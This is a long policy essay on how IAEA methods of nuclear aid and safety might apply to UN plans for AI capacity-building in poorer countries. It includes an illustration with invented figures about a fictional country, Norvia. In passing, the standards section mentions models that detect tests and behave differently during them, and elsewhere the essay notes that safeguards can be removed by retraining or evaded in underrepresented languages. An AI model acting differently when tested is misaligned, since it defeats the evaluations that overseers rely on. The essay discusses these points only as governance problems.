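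Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

In June 2026, after the signing of a 14-point memorandum meant to end the war, Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But by November, Iran was telling the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president threatened further attacks, and that it would resume its safeguards obligations when legal and practical conditions allowed.

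On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from returning, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster.

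Iran has obvious reasons to hide what is left of its programme, but its complaint also points to a weakness in the bargain. A country accepts inspectors partly to reassure other countries that it is not making weapons. If it expects those countries to bomb its sites anyway, it gains less from letting inspectors in.

### What access bought and what it cost

The IAEA's founders hoped that access to nuclear technology would persuade countries to accept limits on weapons. But the technical cooperation programme did not require NPT membership. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, yet they received $24.6 million from 1997 to 2007, most of which went to Pakistan. In 2007 the programme also helped 13 countries that had joined the treaty but had not brought into force the safeguards agreement it requires.

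Reactor exporters set stricter conditions. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material a condition of major nuclear sales to countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status, although it exempted India in 2008. A government that wanted a foreign reactor therefore had a stronger reason to accept inspection than one that wanted a radiotherapy machine.

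Technical cooperation probably secured continued support for the IAEA among countries that had no reactors to inspect. US officials gave this as a reason for paying the full US share. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because countries with no interest in weapons had the least to lose by joining the treaty and might have joined without any aid.

The inspections were very useful. Other governments know that Iran had about 441 kg of highly enriched uranium because inspectors were measuring the stock before the war. Since then, those governments have had to guess where it is.

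A supplier cannot take back skill, however. Fischer, the IAEA's historian, thought that nuclear technology would have spread anyway. Henry Sokolski, a critic whom Hymans quotes, thinks weapons would still have spread without Eisenhower's programme, but later and to fewer countries. India's reactor supports Sokolski's view, but Khan's theft needed no aid project, which supports Fischer's.

Most of the identifiable harm came from transfers related to enrichment, reprocessing, and reactors suited to making plutonium. Governments and smugglers supplied most of these outside the technical cooperation programme. Training an inspector to find a lost radiotherapy source gave a country almost nothing it could use in a bomb. The IAEA could therefore have been much stricter about fuel-cycle help without cutting its work on hospital safety.

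## United Nations plans for AI capacity and the nuclear methods that could fit them

The Global Fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed, would pay for computing power, data and training in countries that have very little of each. It would not require those countries to have a regulator, or anyone to test AI systems before ministries use them. Several of the IAEA's methods could fill part of that gap.

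### The fund and its five tiers

Guterres set out the plan in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which diplomats know as A/79/966. The idea came from his High-level Advisory Body on AI, which wanted a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The plan sorts countries into five tiers:

| Tier | Typical situation | Rules and oversight |
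|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, hardly any specialists, no working AI strategy | Largely absent |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or ministries, first pilots in health and farming | Emerging, often fragmented |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres, start-ups, stronger university courses | Data rules under development |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use in government and business | Laws on discrimination, privacy, security and accountability |
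| 4: AI developers | Companies and laboratories train their own large models | Laws that keep up with new risks |

To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity. This consists of basic skills, computing power, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and some international cooperation. He expects it to be about the same size in every country at first. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

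The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 in two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would contribute voluntarily. A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide decisions, and independent technical panels would assess the proposals. The fund would close once it had met its goals. Even spread over those years, $3 billion would be a large sum by the IAEA's standards, since its technical cooperation programme received roughly a twentieth of that in new resources in 2024.

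Grants would be "needs-based and demand driven", a principle that IAEA members also defend. Some would pay out only when a country reached agreed milestones. For this, Guterres draws on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and links payments to results. His other detailed precedent is the vaccine alliance Gavi. Donors sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi gets the money immediately. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years.

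Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would take $6 trillion to $30 trillion in transactions, so the idea depends on the largest companies joining.

The plan does not mention the IAEA. The health funds are good precedents for raising and distributing money, but they can leave much of the safety work to others. The Global Fund mostly buys medicines that the World Health Organization or an experienced national regulator has already approved. A ministry choosing an AI system has no comparable list of approved products, so a fund that copied only the health model would lack this protection.

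### Where safety appears in the plan

Safety comes up twice in the description of the minimum capacity. Legislators, regulators and officials would learn enough to write laws and "risk and human rights-based guidelines for industry". The country would also have the policies and technical conditions for "safe experimentation with AI". A government could plausibly meet both aims by sending officials on a course and adopting a policy document.

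A tier 0 country is supposed to create only one institution, a national AI centre. Its staff would manage shared resources, assess what each sector needs, lead training and take part in international work on standards. Most of this work promotes AI. If the country has no other AI body, ministers will probably ask the centre to judge AI systems as well, and it will then combine promotion with oversight, as Brazil's nuclear commission did for decades.

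Guterres's plan suggests that debt relief could depend on milestones such as a minimum of computing infrastructure, a certain number of trained AI professionals, or a national strategy by a fixed date. The fund's annual report would cover changes in AI capability and use, and their effects on development. Norvia, the invented country from earlier sections, could do well on all of these measures even if nobody there had ever tested an AI system.

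A useful example in the plan is a German training course that teaches officials to assess the impact of algorithms and write rules for buying AI. According to the United Nations, more than 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The statistic is strange because governments adopt strategies, and several graduates may be counting the same one. It also doesn't show whether anyone now checks what ministries buy.

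### What existed by December 2026

The UN has not yet announced any money for the fund. The General Assembly asked Guterres only for financing options, and the UN's tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, lists a single milestone, the delivery of his report, as completed. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July he said he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund, as L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance* reported. Later that month in Shanghai, he promised recommendations soon.

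UN accounts of the New Delhi and Shanghai speeches name no government, foundation or company that has pledged anything to the fund. The UN's news coverage of the November summit in Barbados still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the donors. The Decoder's *Google commits $120 million to global AI education* describes the company's own programme, not a pledge to the UN.

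The UN has made more progress with a network of training centres, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by February, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, and Trinidad and Tobago. By July there were more than 20, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Members have adopted a framework for cooperation, and each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide.

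So far those services are mostly courses. At a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), an Indian official said his country offers about 10,000 fully funded training places a year across all subjects and plans more on AI. A Saudi centre runs a 26-hour online course for women that 6,000 people from 86 countries have finished. The organisers report a completion rate of 89%, but 29,000 women registered, so the rate must exclude most of them. These courses widen access to AI skills, but they do not prepare anyone to inspect a hospital's AI system.

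The strongest UN case for safety capacity comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts the UN appointed in February. The panel published a brief on capacity-building just before the November summit. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), its main advice is that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, depending on the problem. The panel also wants guardrails for the most advanced models before and during deployment. A UN summary, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that their safety protections are easier to get around in some of them, so a model that is safe enough in London may be unsafe in a village clinic where people use one of those languages.

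### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

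His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he describes it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That resembles the role of the IAEA's safety standards, which most governments may adopt or ignore. Even so, the news agency AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete.

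The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks. 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, and that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people.

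Her argument is the simplest case for pairing. But the fund and the risk framework are still separate proposals, and receiving money from the fund does not yet depend on using the framework.

### A safety condition on larger grants

The IAEA will not buy a radioactive source for a country that lacks adequate safety measures for it. The AI fund could adopt a similar rule for grants above, say, $5 million and for any grant that would bring AI into medical care, welfare payments or policing. The government would have to name an office that can suspend the system and show that someone had tested it in the languages people will use. As with radioactive sources, the test should depend on the use, because a tool that translates farming leaflets can do less harm than one that advises nurses on doses.

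The technical panels in Guterres's plan could check all this, since they would be reading the proposals anyway. They would need both AI specialists and people who have run or regulated public services.

Developing countries would probably object, as the G-77 and China do to conditions on nuclear aid. They would have a good argument, because donors would be asking the poorest governments to assess risks before deployment, which most donors do not require at home. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 83% have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, takes these figures from coverage of the Scientific Panel's brief. The fund could partly answer the objection by asking donor governments to apply the same rule to their own public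 services.

A tier 0 country also cannot meet the condition until somebody helps it hire and train people. The first grant should therefore pay for that capacity and carry no such condition. This need not cost much. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Even if the fund raised only $1 billion, 5% of it would provide about $540,000 for each of them. That is slightly more than the Model Project spent on the average country over ten years, though prices have risen since.

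Like the IAEA's rule, the condition would cover only what the fund pays for. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme warned in July that AI is already entering countries through procurement and vendors faster than institutions can adapt (transcript in United Nations, *Bridging AI divides*, 2026). A national office with powers over every public AI system would therefore be more useful than a careful check of one grant.

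### Grading countries in steps

The UN's five tiers measure how much AI capacity a country has. Safety would need a separate scale, because a country with excellent data centres can reach tier 2 even if nobody checks what runs in them.

Some of the information needed for a first assessment already exists. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a method for assessing whether a country is ready to apply UNESCO's ethical principles for AI, and about 80 countries have used it or are doing so. El Salvador published its assessment in June 2026. Its vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the July session that the country stood out in the region on one measure of legislation, but that the assessors had found a gap between towns and the countryside. A strong score for laws is encouraging but, as in the Model Project, does not guarantee that inspections take place.

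UNESCO could supply the first profile and agree on a work plan with the government, as IAEA staff did in the Model Project. A different body should award the later grades, because UNESCO would otherwise be judging the results of its own help. The fund's technical panels could award them with visiting experts.

Recipients may complain that grading is slow and intrusive. The Model Project supports the complaint about slowness, because countries took about six years to complete its first milestone, while Guterres wants to move countries up a tier in two to four years. A grading scheme for AI should therefore start with steps a ministry can take without waiting for parliament, such as testing a system or recording its failures.

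### Peer review of AI regulators

A peer review needs a regulator to examine and a standard to compare it with. Few tier 0 countries have such a regulator, and the UN does not yet have a standard. The risk framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown could serve as one if governments agree on it and its requirements are specific. For example, a reviewer could check a rule that "an official must be able to suspend a public AI system within 24 hours", but not an instruction to "promote responsible AI".

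The new network could host the reviews, but many of its members are poorly suited to conducting them. India nominated its technical university in Madras, and Brazil nominated two federal universities. These universities can teach machine learning but have never had to order a ministry to shut down a system. Reviewers should come from data protection authorities, medical device regulators and national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could organise the visits.

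Governments will object that outsiders are inspecting them, and the UN could reduce the suspicion by first reviewing a rich country that volunteers. Given the OECD figures, reviewers would probably find plenty of improvements to recommend in a donor country. A reviewer from Kenya or Vietnam would also learn how an established office works.

The rules should set the date of the follow-up visit in advance and require the government to publish what it has done about each finding. Japan's nuclear regulator postponed its follow-up visit until it felt ready, and the Fukushima accident happened before the visit took place.

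### Regional testing centres

Shared testing is probably the easiest of these methods to start, because Bridgetown participants have already proposed the expensive part, a regional pool of GPUs. The pool could reserve a tenth of its time for testing. The centre would also need specialists in health or whatever other field the system covers, test questions written with native speakers, and agreements that let it examine companies' models.

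Suppose several Caribbean governments want the same AI assistant for their clinics. A centre in Trinidad and Tobago, which has joined the network, asks it the same 1,000 dangerous questions in English and in a local creole. The assistant gives 20 harmful answers in English and 150 in creole. Every government in the group can use that result without employing its own testers. Each health ministry then decides whether to reject the assistant, restrict it or ask the company to improve it.

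Encode Justice (2025), a youth group that campaigns on AI, has proposed that richer countries help set up AI safety institutes in the Global South, starting with a six-month feasibility study. Separate institutes in 92 vulnerable countries would compete for the same few specialists. Regional centres with a small national office in each country seem more realistic.

Testers will probably have to compete for computing time. Universities and start-ups will want as much of it as they can get, and ministers may favour start-ups because a new company is easier to show visitors than a failed test. The founding agreement should therefore protect the testers' share. Smaller members may also worry that the host country's languages will come first, so they should have a guaranteed number of tests each year.

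The same centres could collect reports of failures. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The OECD is supporting work on a common format for AI incident reports, which its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, discusses in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A regional centre using the format could warn its other members when one clinic found a serious fault.

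### Advice independent of suppliers

Governments that buy Russian reactors often learn regulation from Russian experts. AI buyers may be in a similar position, because free training and software tend to come from companies that want to sell to them. Under Guterres's plan, which openly allows for this commercial interest, companies could offer cheap services and gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools" in return, and a matching service would connect them with countries.

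El Salvador shows how attractive such offers are. The government gave students more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, uses Google's classroom software every day, and obtained free AI tutors for all public school students through an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI. Ulloa presented this as a great success, and it may be one, but a free product may never go through a tender, so the officials who check contracts may never see it. El Salvador created its National Artificial Intelligence Agency under a law for promoting AI.

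Even courses that look neutral can have a supplier behind them. The Saudi course for women, for example, ends with a Microsoft certificate. China has nominated a centre to the UN network. Because Chinese companies sell AI abroad, a Chinese centre that trained foreign regulators would have a conflict of interest like the one facing Russian advisers in Bangladesh, as would an American company that trained them.

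Refusing all help from suppliers would be foolish, since they know their own models best and many tier 0 countries have nobody else to ask. A workable rule would let anyone train the people who use AI, but would require the people who evaluate it to have at least one teacher and one adviser with no stake in the sale. Advisers would disclose who pays them. The fund could keep a list of independent experts and pay for their time, so that ministries can consult one before signing a contract.

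Companies may object that this treats them as suspects, and governments may object that the independent adviser costs money while the company's adviser is free. But the fee is small compared with the cost of replacing a system that a whole school or hospital network depends on.

### The buyer's right to switch it off

In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency. She agreed that it should, and said it had to be "a condition of the sale" that the buyer could say "that's it. No more".

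This condition differs from the IAEA's because the recipient sets it and the supplier must meet it, so the G-77's usual complaint about donor interference doesn't apply. The condition also gives a poor country some control before it has a full regulator, because a health minister can use a contract without waiting for a new law.

A clause alone is not enough. If the model runs on the company's computers, the ministry needs a way to cut its own connection without asking the company. If it runs on the ministry's computers, staff need to know how to shut it down. In both cases the hospital must be able to work without the model the next morning, so the contract should require practice runs. To stop a private bank or a criminal from using the same model elsewhere in the country, the government would also need a law and the cooperation of companies abroad.

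Barbados is a small market, so a large supplier could decline its terms. A fund buying for 40 countries would be harder to refuse. It could write the switch into a standard contract and accept free services only from companies that sign it. French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested a similar rule on a larger scale, requiring companies to agree to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Some suppliers will warn that such terms slow the spread of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South, although he also thought it was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety".

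### An illustration: three payments to Norvia

The following grant is an illustration with invented figures. Norvia is at tier 0 and wants an AI assistant to advise nurses in two local languages at its 300 public clinics. The fund offers $12 million in three payments.

Reviewers grade Norvia from 0 to 3 in five areas. A 0 means nothing exists, a 1 means the work has started or exists mainly on paper, a 2 means it works for the clinic project, and a 3 means it works across the public health system. Unlike on the Model Project's scale, a plan earns no extra credit.

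| Area | At the start | Needed for the second payment | Needed for the third payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1: a data protection law, nothing on AI | 1: no change | 2: a ministerial order lets the safety office stop the assistant |
| Staff | 0: nobody has the job | 1: three people hired and in training | 2: three trained people on the state payroll |
| Testing | 0: none | 2: tests done in both languages, serious faults fixed | 3: tests of every AI system in public health before use |
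| Incident reporting | 0: none | 1: a phone line and a form in the pilot clinics | 2: serious reports from the project investigated within 30 days |
| Procurement | 0: no checks on what the ministry buys | 2: an off switch in the assistant's contract, which clinics have tried | 3: the same terms in all the health ministry's AI contracts |

The first payment, $2 million, comes when Norvia signs. Half pays for the safety office and for tests at a regional centre. The other half pays to put the assistant in ten clinics, where it may only book appointments until the tests are finished. The second payment, $4 million after about 18 months, pays to extend it to 100 clinics, and the assistant may then advise nurses. The third, $6 million after about three years, pays for the remaining 200 clinics.

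Norvia has to reach the required grade in every area, because an average would hide the gaps. Suppose after 18 months it has passed an excellent law (3), rewritten all its contracts (3), hired its three people (1) and opened the phone line (1), but has not tested the assistant (0). Its grades add up to 8, while the required grades add up to only 7. It still doesn't get the $4 million, because nobody knows what the assistant will tell a nurse in the local languages. The fund should keep paying for the missing tests, because otherwise Norvia could never qualify.

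Two foreign reviewers and a tester from the regional centre would award the grades. They would choose which clinics to visit, ask a nurse to switch the assistant off, and follow a few incident reports from the first phone call to the final decision. They should not mark Norvia down for having many reports, since a clinic that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have failed to report them.

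The requirement for state-paid staff would probably cause the most argument. Norvia's finance ministry would rather have the fund pay the salaries, and the fund could do so for the first three years. But 300 clinics will still be using the assistant after the last payment, when the fund has no more money to withhold, so Norvia needs to be paying the staff who oversee the assistant by then. The grant agreement should also let the reviewers return two years later and publish how many of the three staff are still there.

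## Where the comparison with AI fails

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about weapons and inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and sorts them under four headings: the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. A few of the works propose sharing AI's benefits, but no heading covers helping poorer countries build regulators. Many well-known objections to an "IAEA for AI" therefore concern safeguards and do not apply to the agency's work on hospital safety. Other differences between the two technologies do affect that work.

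### The debate over the analogy

In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, Law and Ho (2023) come closest to discussing pairing, because they ask what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's dual task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. According to Hatz, they point out that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and advise against copying any single institution, which still leaves room to borrow parts of one.

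In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, offers a fuller plan. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep AI chips from outsiders who might undercut the other two commitments. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips. O'Keefe admits that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. He also worries that a country could accept the benefits, then leave the group and keep the computers and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

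*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks the nuclear model may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, costs a lot to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that governments can monitor. He advises against any rule that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights, because the US government tried to stop encryption software from spreading and failed.

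Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding concluded that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the same problem. Safer Chinese AI would also protect Americans, but technical help might make that AI more capable, so the commentary favors sharing risk-management procedures and incident reports instead.

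The critics mostly object to treating AI like bomb material. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because it is software that people use in every part of society. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary, adds that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. It argues instead for bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects several overlapping institutions instead of one agency.

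More than 60 specialists discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in Washington in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises their view of it as "informative and incomplete". They doubted that a model based on the IAEA would work, partly because private companies lead AI research while governments led nuclear research.

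Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is a good defence, but it requires examining each method separately, because a difference between nuclear technology and AI that ruins one method may hardly affect another.

### Supply: anyone can download a capable model

The IAEA can enforce its purchase rule because it buys the radioactive source and can refuse to. AI is much harder to withhold, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

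Raschka compared only models available to the public, so the companies' private models may be further ahead. The lag also depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch researcher Barry found a longer lag for cybersecurity.

For a clinic, even seven months hardly matters. If the UN's proposed fund turned down Norvia's application for an AI assistant, the health ministry could download a model nearly as good that week, and nobody would have tested it in the local languages. A ban in one country would change little. Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban could not have recalled the Chinese models people had already downloaded.

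A large model still needs expensive computers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each it takes up more than a terabyte of memory, far more than a clinic's computer has. A funder can therefore attach conditions to computing time, subsidised access to closed models and the public contracts it pays for.

Governments that control chip exports have more leverage than a fund, but they use it for their own purposes, and the conditions they attach would do little for a patient in Norvia. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups for chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by May 2025 the Trump administration was planning to replace it with something simpler. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wanted the United States to attach safeguards to data centres in the Gulf so that Saudi Arabia and the United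 Arab Emirates would not overtake it in computing power.

They would also miss small models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal. A fund can decide what its own money buys, but it cannot keep AI out of a country by refusing to pay.

### Standards: no agreed unit of danger

Inspectors measure radiation doses in sieverts, and the Basic Safety Standards limit workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years. A nurse who averages 30 millisieverts a year over that period exceeds the limit whether she works in Ghana or Lithuania.

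AI safety has no such unit. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. They also decide how much risk is too much, without outside verification, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share.

A model may also have memorised a test's answers during training, and many tests have become so easy that they no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. Some models may detect a test and behave differently during it, whereas a caesium source gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is there.

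But much of what the IAEA asks of a country, such as a law and working inspections, doesn't involve measuring radiation dose. A reviewer can check the AI equivalents just as easily.

A ministry also doesn't need an international unit to see that an assistant does much worse in one language than in another. But it has to decide how many harmful answers to accept. Norvia might allow five in 1,000 and its neighbour 20, and a foreign reviewer would have no agreed standard for calling either limit wrong.

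### Reach: the model is made and updated abroad

A radiation inspector can enter a hospital, take a reading and seal the machine, but an AI assistant may run on a company's computers in another country, and the company can change it overnight. If Norvia tests the assistant in March and the company replaces the model in June, the March results describe a model that clinics no longer use. The United Nations panel concludes that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

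Nuclear regulators face a milder form of this problem, because a foreign manufacturer cannot remotely alter a reactor part once it is installed.

A contract can restore some control by requiring the company to announce each update and keep the old version running until the ministry has tested the new one. Such terms cover only the systems the government buys, so they don't apply when a nurse asks a chatbot on her own phone.

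Open-weight models make inspection easier, although they weaken the purchase rule. A ministry that runs one on its own computers can keep the same version for years, let testers examine it closely and keep patients' data in the country. The developer cannot withdraw it. But the United Nations panel points out that other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot see or stop the misuse.

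### Pace: six years for one milestone

Countries took about six years on average to reach the first Model Project milestone. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI use that costs $5 million today would cost about $385,000 next year and $30,000 the year after.

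As AI systems get cheaper, a safety condition that applied only to grants above $5 million could soon miss systems it was meant to cover. Whole projects will not get cheaper as quickly, because clinics still have to train nurses and pay for electricity. Even so, the condition should depend mainly on what the system does and only secondarily on its price.

The Milestones approach for nuclear power is the part of the precedent that fits AI least well, because AI can be adopted so quickly. A reactor takes years to build, which gives a government time to prepare its regulator before the fuel arrives. A ministry can start using an AI model in an afternoon, and its staff may already have been using one for months. The Milestones sequence takes 10 to 15 years, and the AI models it was meant to prepare for would be out of use long before it ended.

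Much of the delay in the Model Project, though, came from parliaments, elections and low salaries. Once a country has an office that can suspend any public AI system, it does not need a new law for each new model.

Falling costs also help the testers. Epoch AI's figures for a PhD-level science test imply that the cost of answering 1,000 questions to the same standard fell from about $300 in January 2025 to about 40 cents in under 18 months. Norvia could afford to repeat its tests after every update, although it would still have to pay native speakers to judge the answers.

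### Exchange: little for recipients to give up

The inspections that countries accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty made their neighbours and the donors safer. The poorest countries seem to have little comparable to offer in an AI bargain. Norvia trains no large models, so a promise not to build dangerous ones would not change what it does or make anyone safer. An exchange like the one O'Keefe proposes makes more sense for a country with large data centres, because such a country could do some damage if it broke the agreement.

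Donors supported IAEA technical cooperation partly to keep countries under inspection. A fund for AI capacity would have to persuade donors to contribute without that argument.

The safety work needs no such exchange. Through the Model Project, the IAEA asked governments to protect their own workers and patients, and testing a clinic's AI assistant would likewise benefit the people who use the clinic.

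Donors might still get incident reports in return. If nurses in Norvia find that an assistant recommends the wrong dose in a local language, every other country using the same model would want to know. RAND considers incident reporting one of the safer subjects for cooperation even with China, so sharing reports with Norvia should not be controversial. The reports are useful, but donors are unlikely to value them as highly as inspections that might reveal a bomb programme.

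### Location: the gravest risks may start elsewhere

A lost radioactive source mostly harms people nearby, so Brazil's inspectors mainly protect Brazilians. Chernobyl, which spread contamination across Europe, was an exception.

The worst dangers from AI may begin in the countries that fund the aid. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the United Nations panel, and private companies produced 91% of notable models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users (United Nations, 2026).

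An inspector in Norvia can do nothing about a dangerous model inside a laboratory in California. Paying for her training might even give rich governments an excuse not to regulate their own developers.

She can still prevent harm at home, where there may be a lot of it. The United Nations panel thinks developing countries are especially vulnerable to misuse of AI, partly because they have fewer means to deal with it. One of its examples is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch.

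Some serious attacks could also start in a country with no AI developers, because criminals can run open-weight models almost anywhere. A government with its own specialists can also press the countries where developers are based. According to the panel, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

Pairing AI access with safety capacity does not replace rules for AI developers. Nuclear governance divided the work in the same way. The Model Project dealt with radiation sources in hospitals, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety covered power plants.

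### Which nuclear methods survive

The differences appear here in order of how much damage they do to a nuclear method:

| Difference | Method it damages most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Access in return for inspection | Almost nothing for countries without large developers or data centres |
| Supply | Refusing to buy a source | Conditions on what the fund itself pays for |
| Pace | The Milestones approach | Short steps tied to one project |
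| Standards | Peer review against shared standards | Reviews of offices and their procedures |
| Reach | Inspection on site | Contract terms and outside testing |
| Location | None | Every surviving method, but mainly against local harm |

Exchange comes first because the original Atoms for Peace bargain has no real equivalent for a country like Norvia. Supply comes second because a refusal by the fund would no longer keep the technology out, although the IAEA's own rule never covered private imports either. Location comes last only because it doesn't make any particular method fail, but it is the most important difference for someone whose main fear is a global catastrophe, since even a perfectly run capacity fund would barely reduce that risk.

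Shared testing centres transfer best to AI. They do not depend on withholding anything, they become cheaper to run as AI gets cheaper, and a group of countries has a better chance than one ministry of persuading a company to allow tests. Independent advice on contracts also transfers, and ministries may need it more than nuclear regulators do because they can inspect so little themselves.

A safety condition can still work for a particular project, as long as the fund does not treat it as control over AI in the whole country. Reviewers can grade what they can see, such as trained staff and a tested off switch. Full peer review has to wait until governments agree on a standard, but until then reviewers could check whether an office follows its own rules.

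Training also carries over to AI, but keeping the trainees may be harder than it was for radiation regulators. A radiation inspector who takes a better job usually has to move to another hospital, company or country, while an AI tester may be able to work for a foreign company from home.
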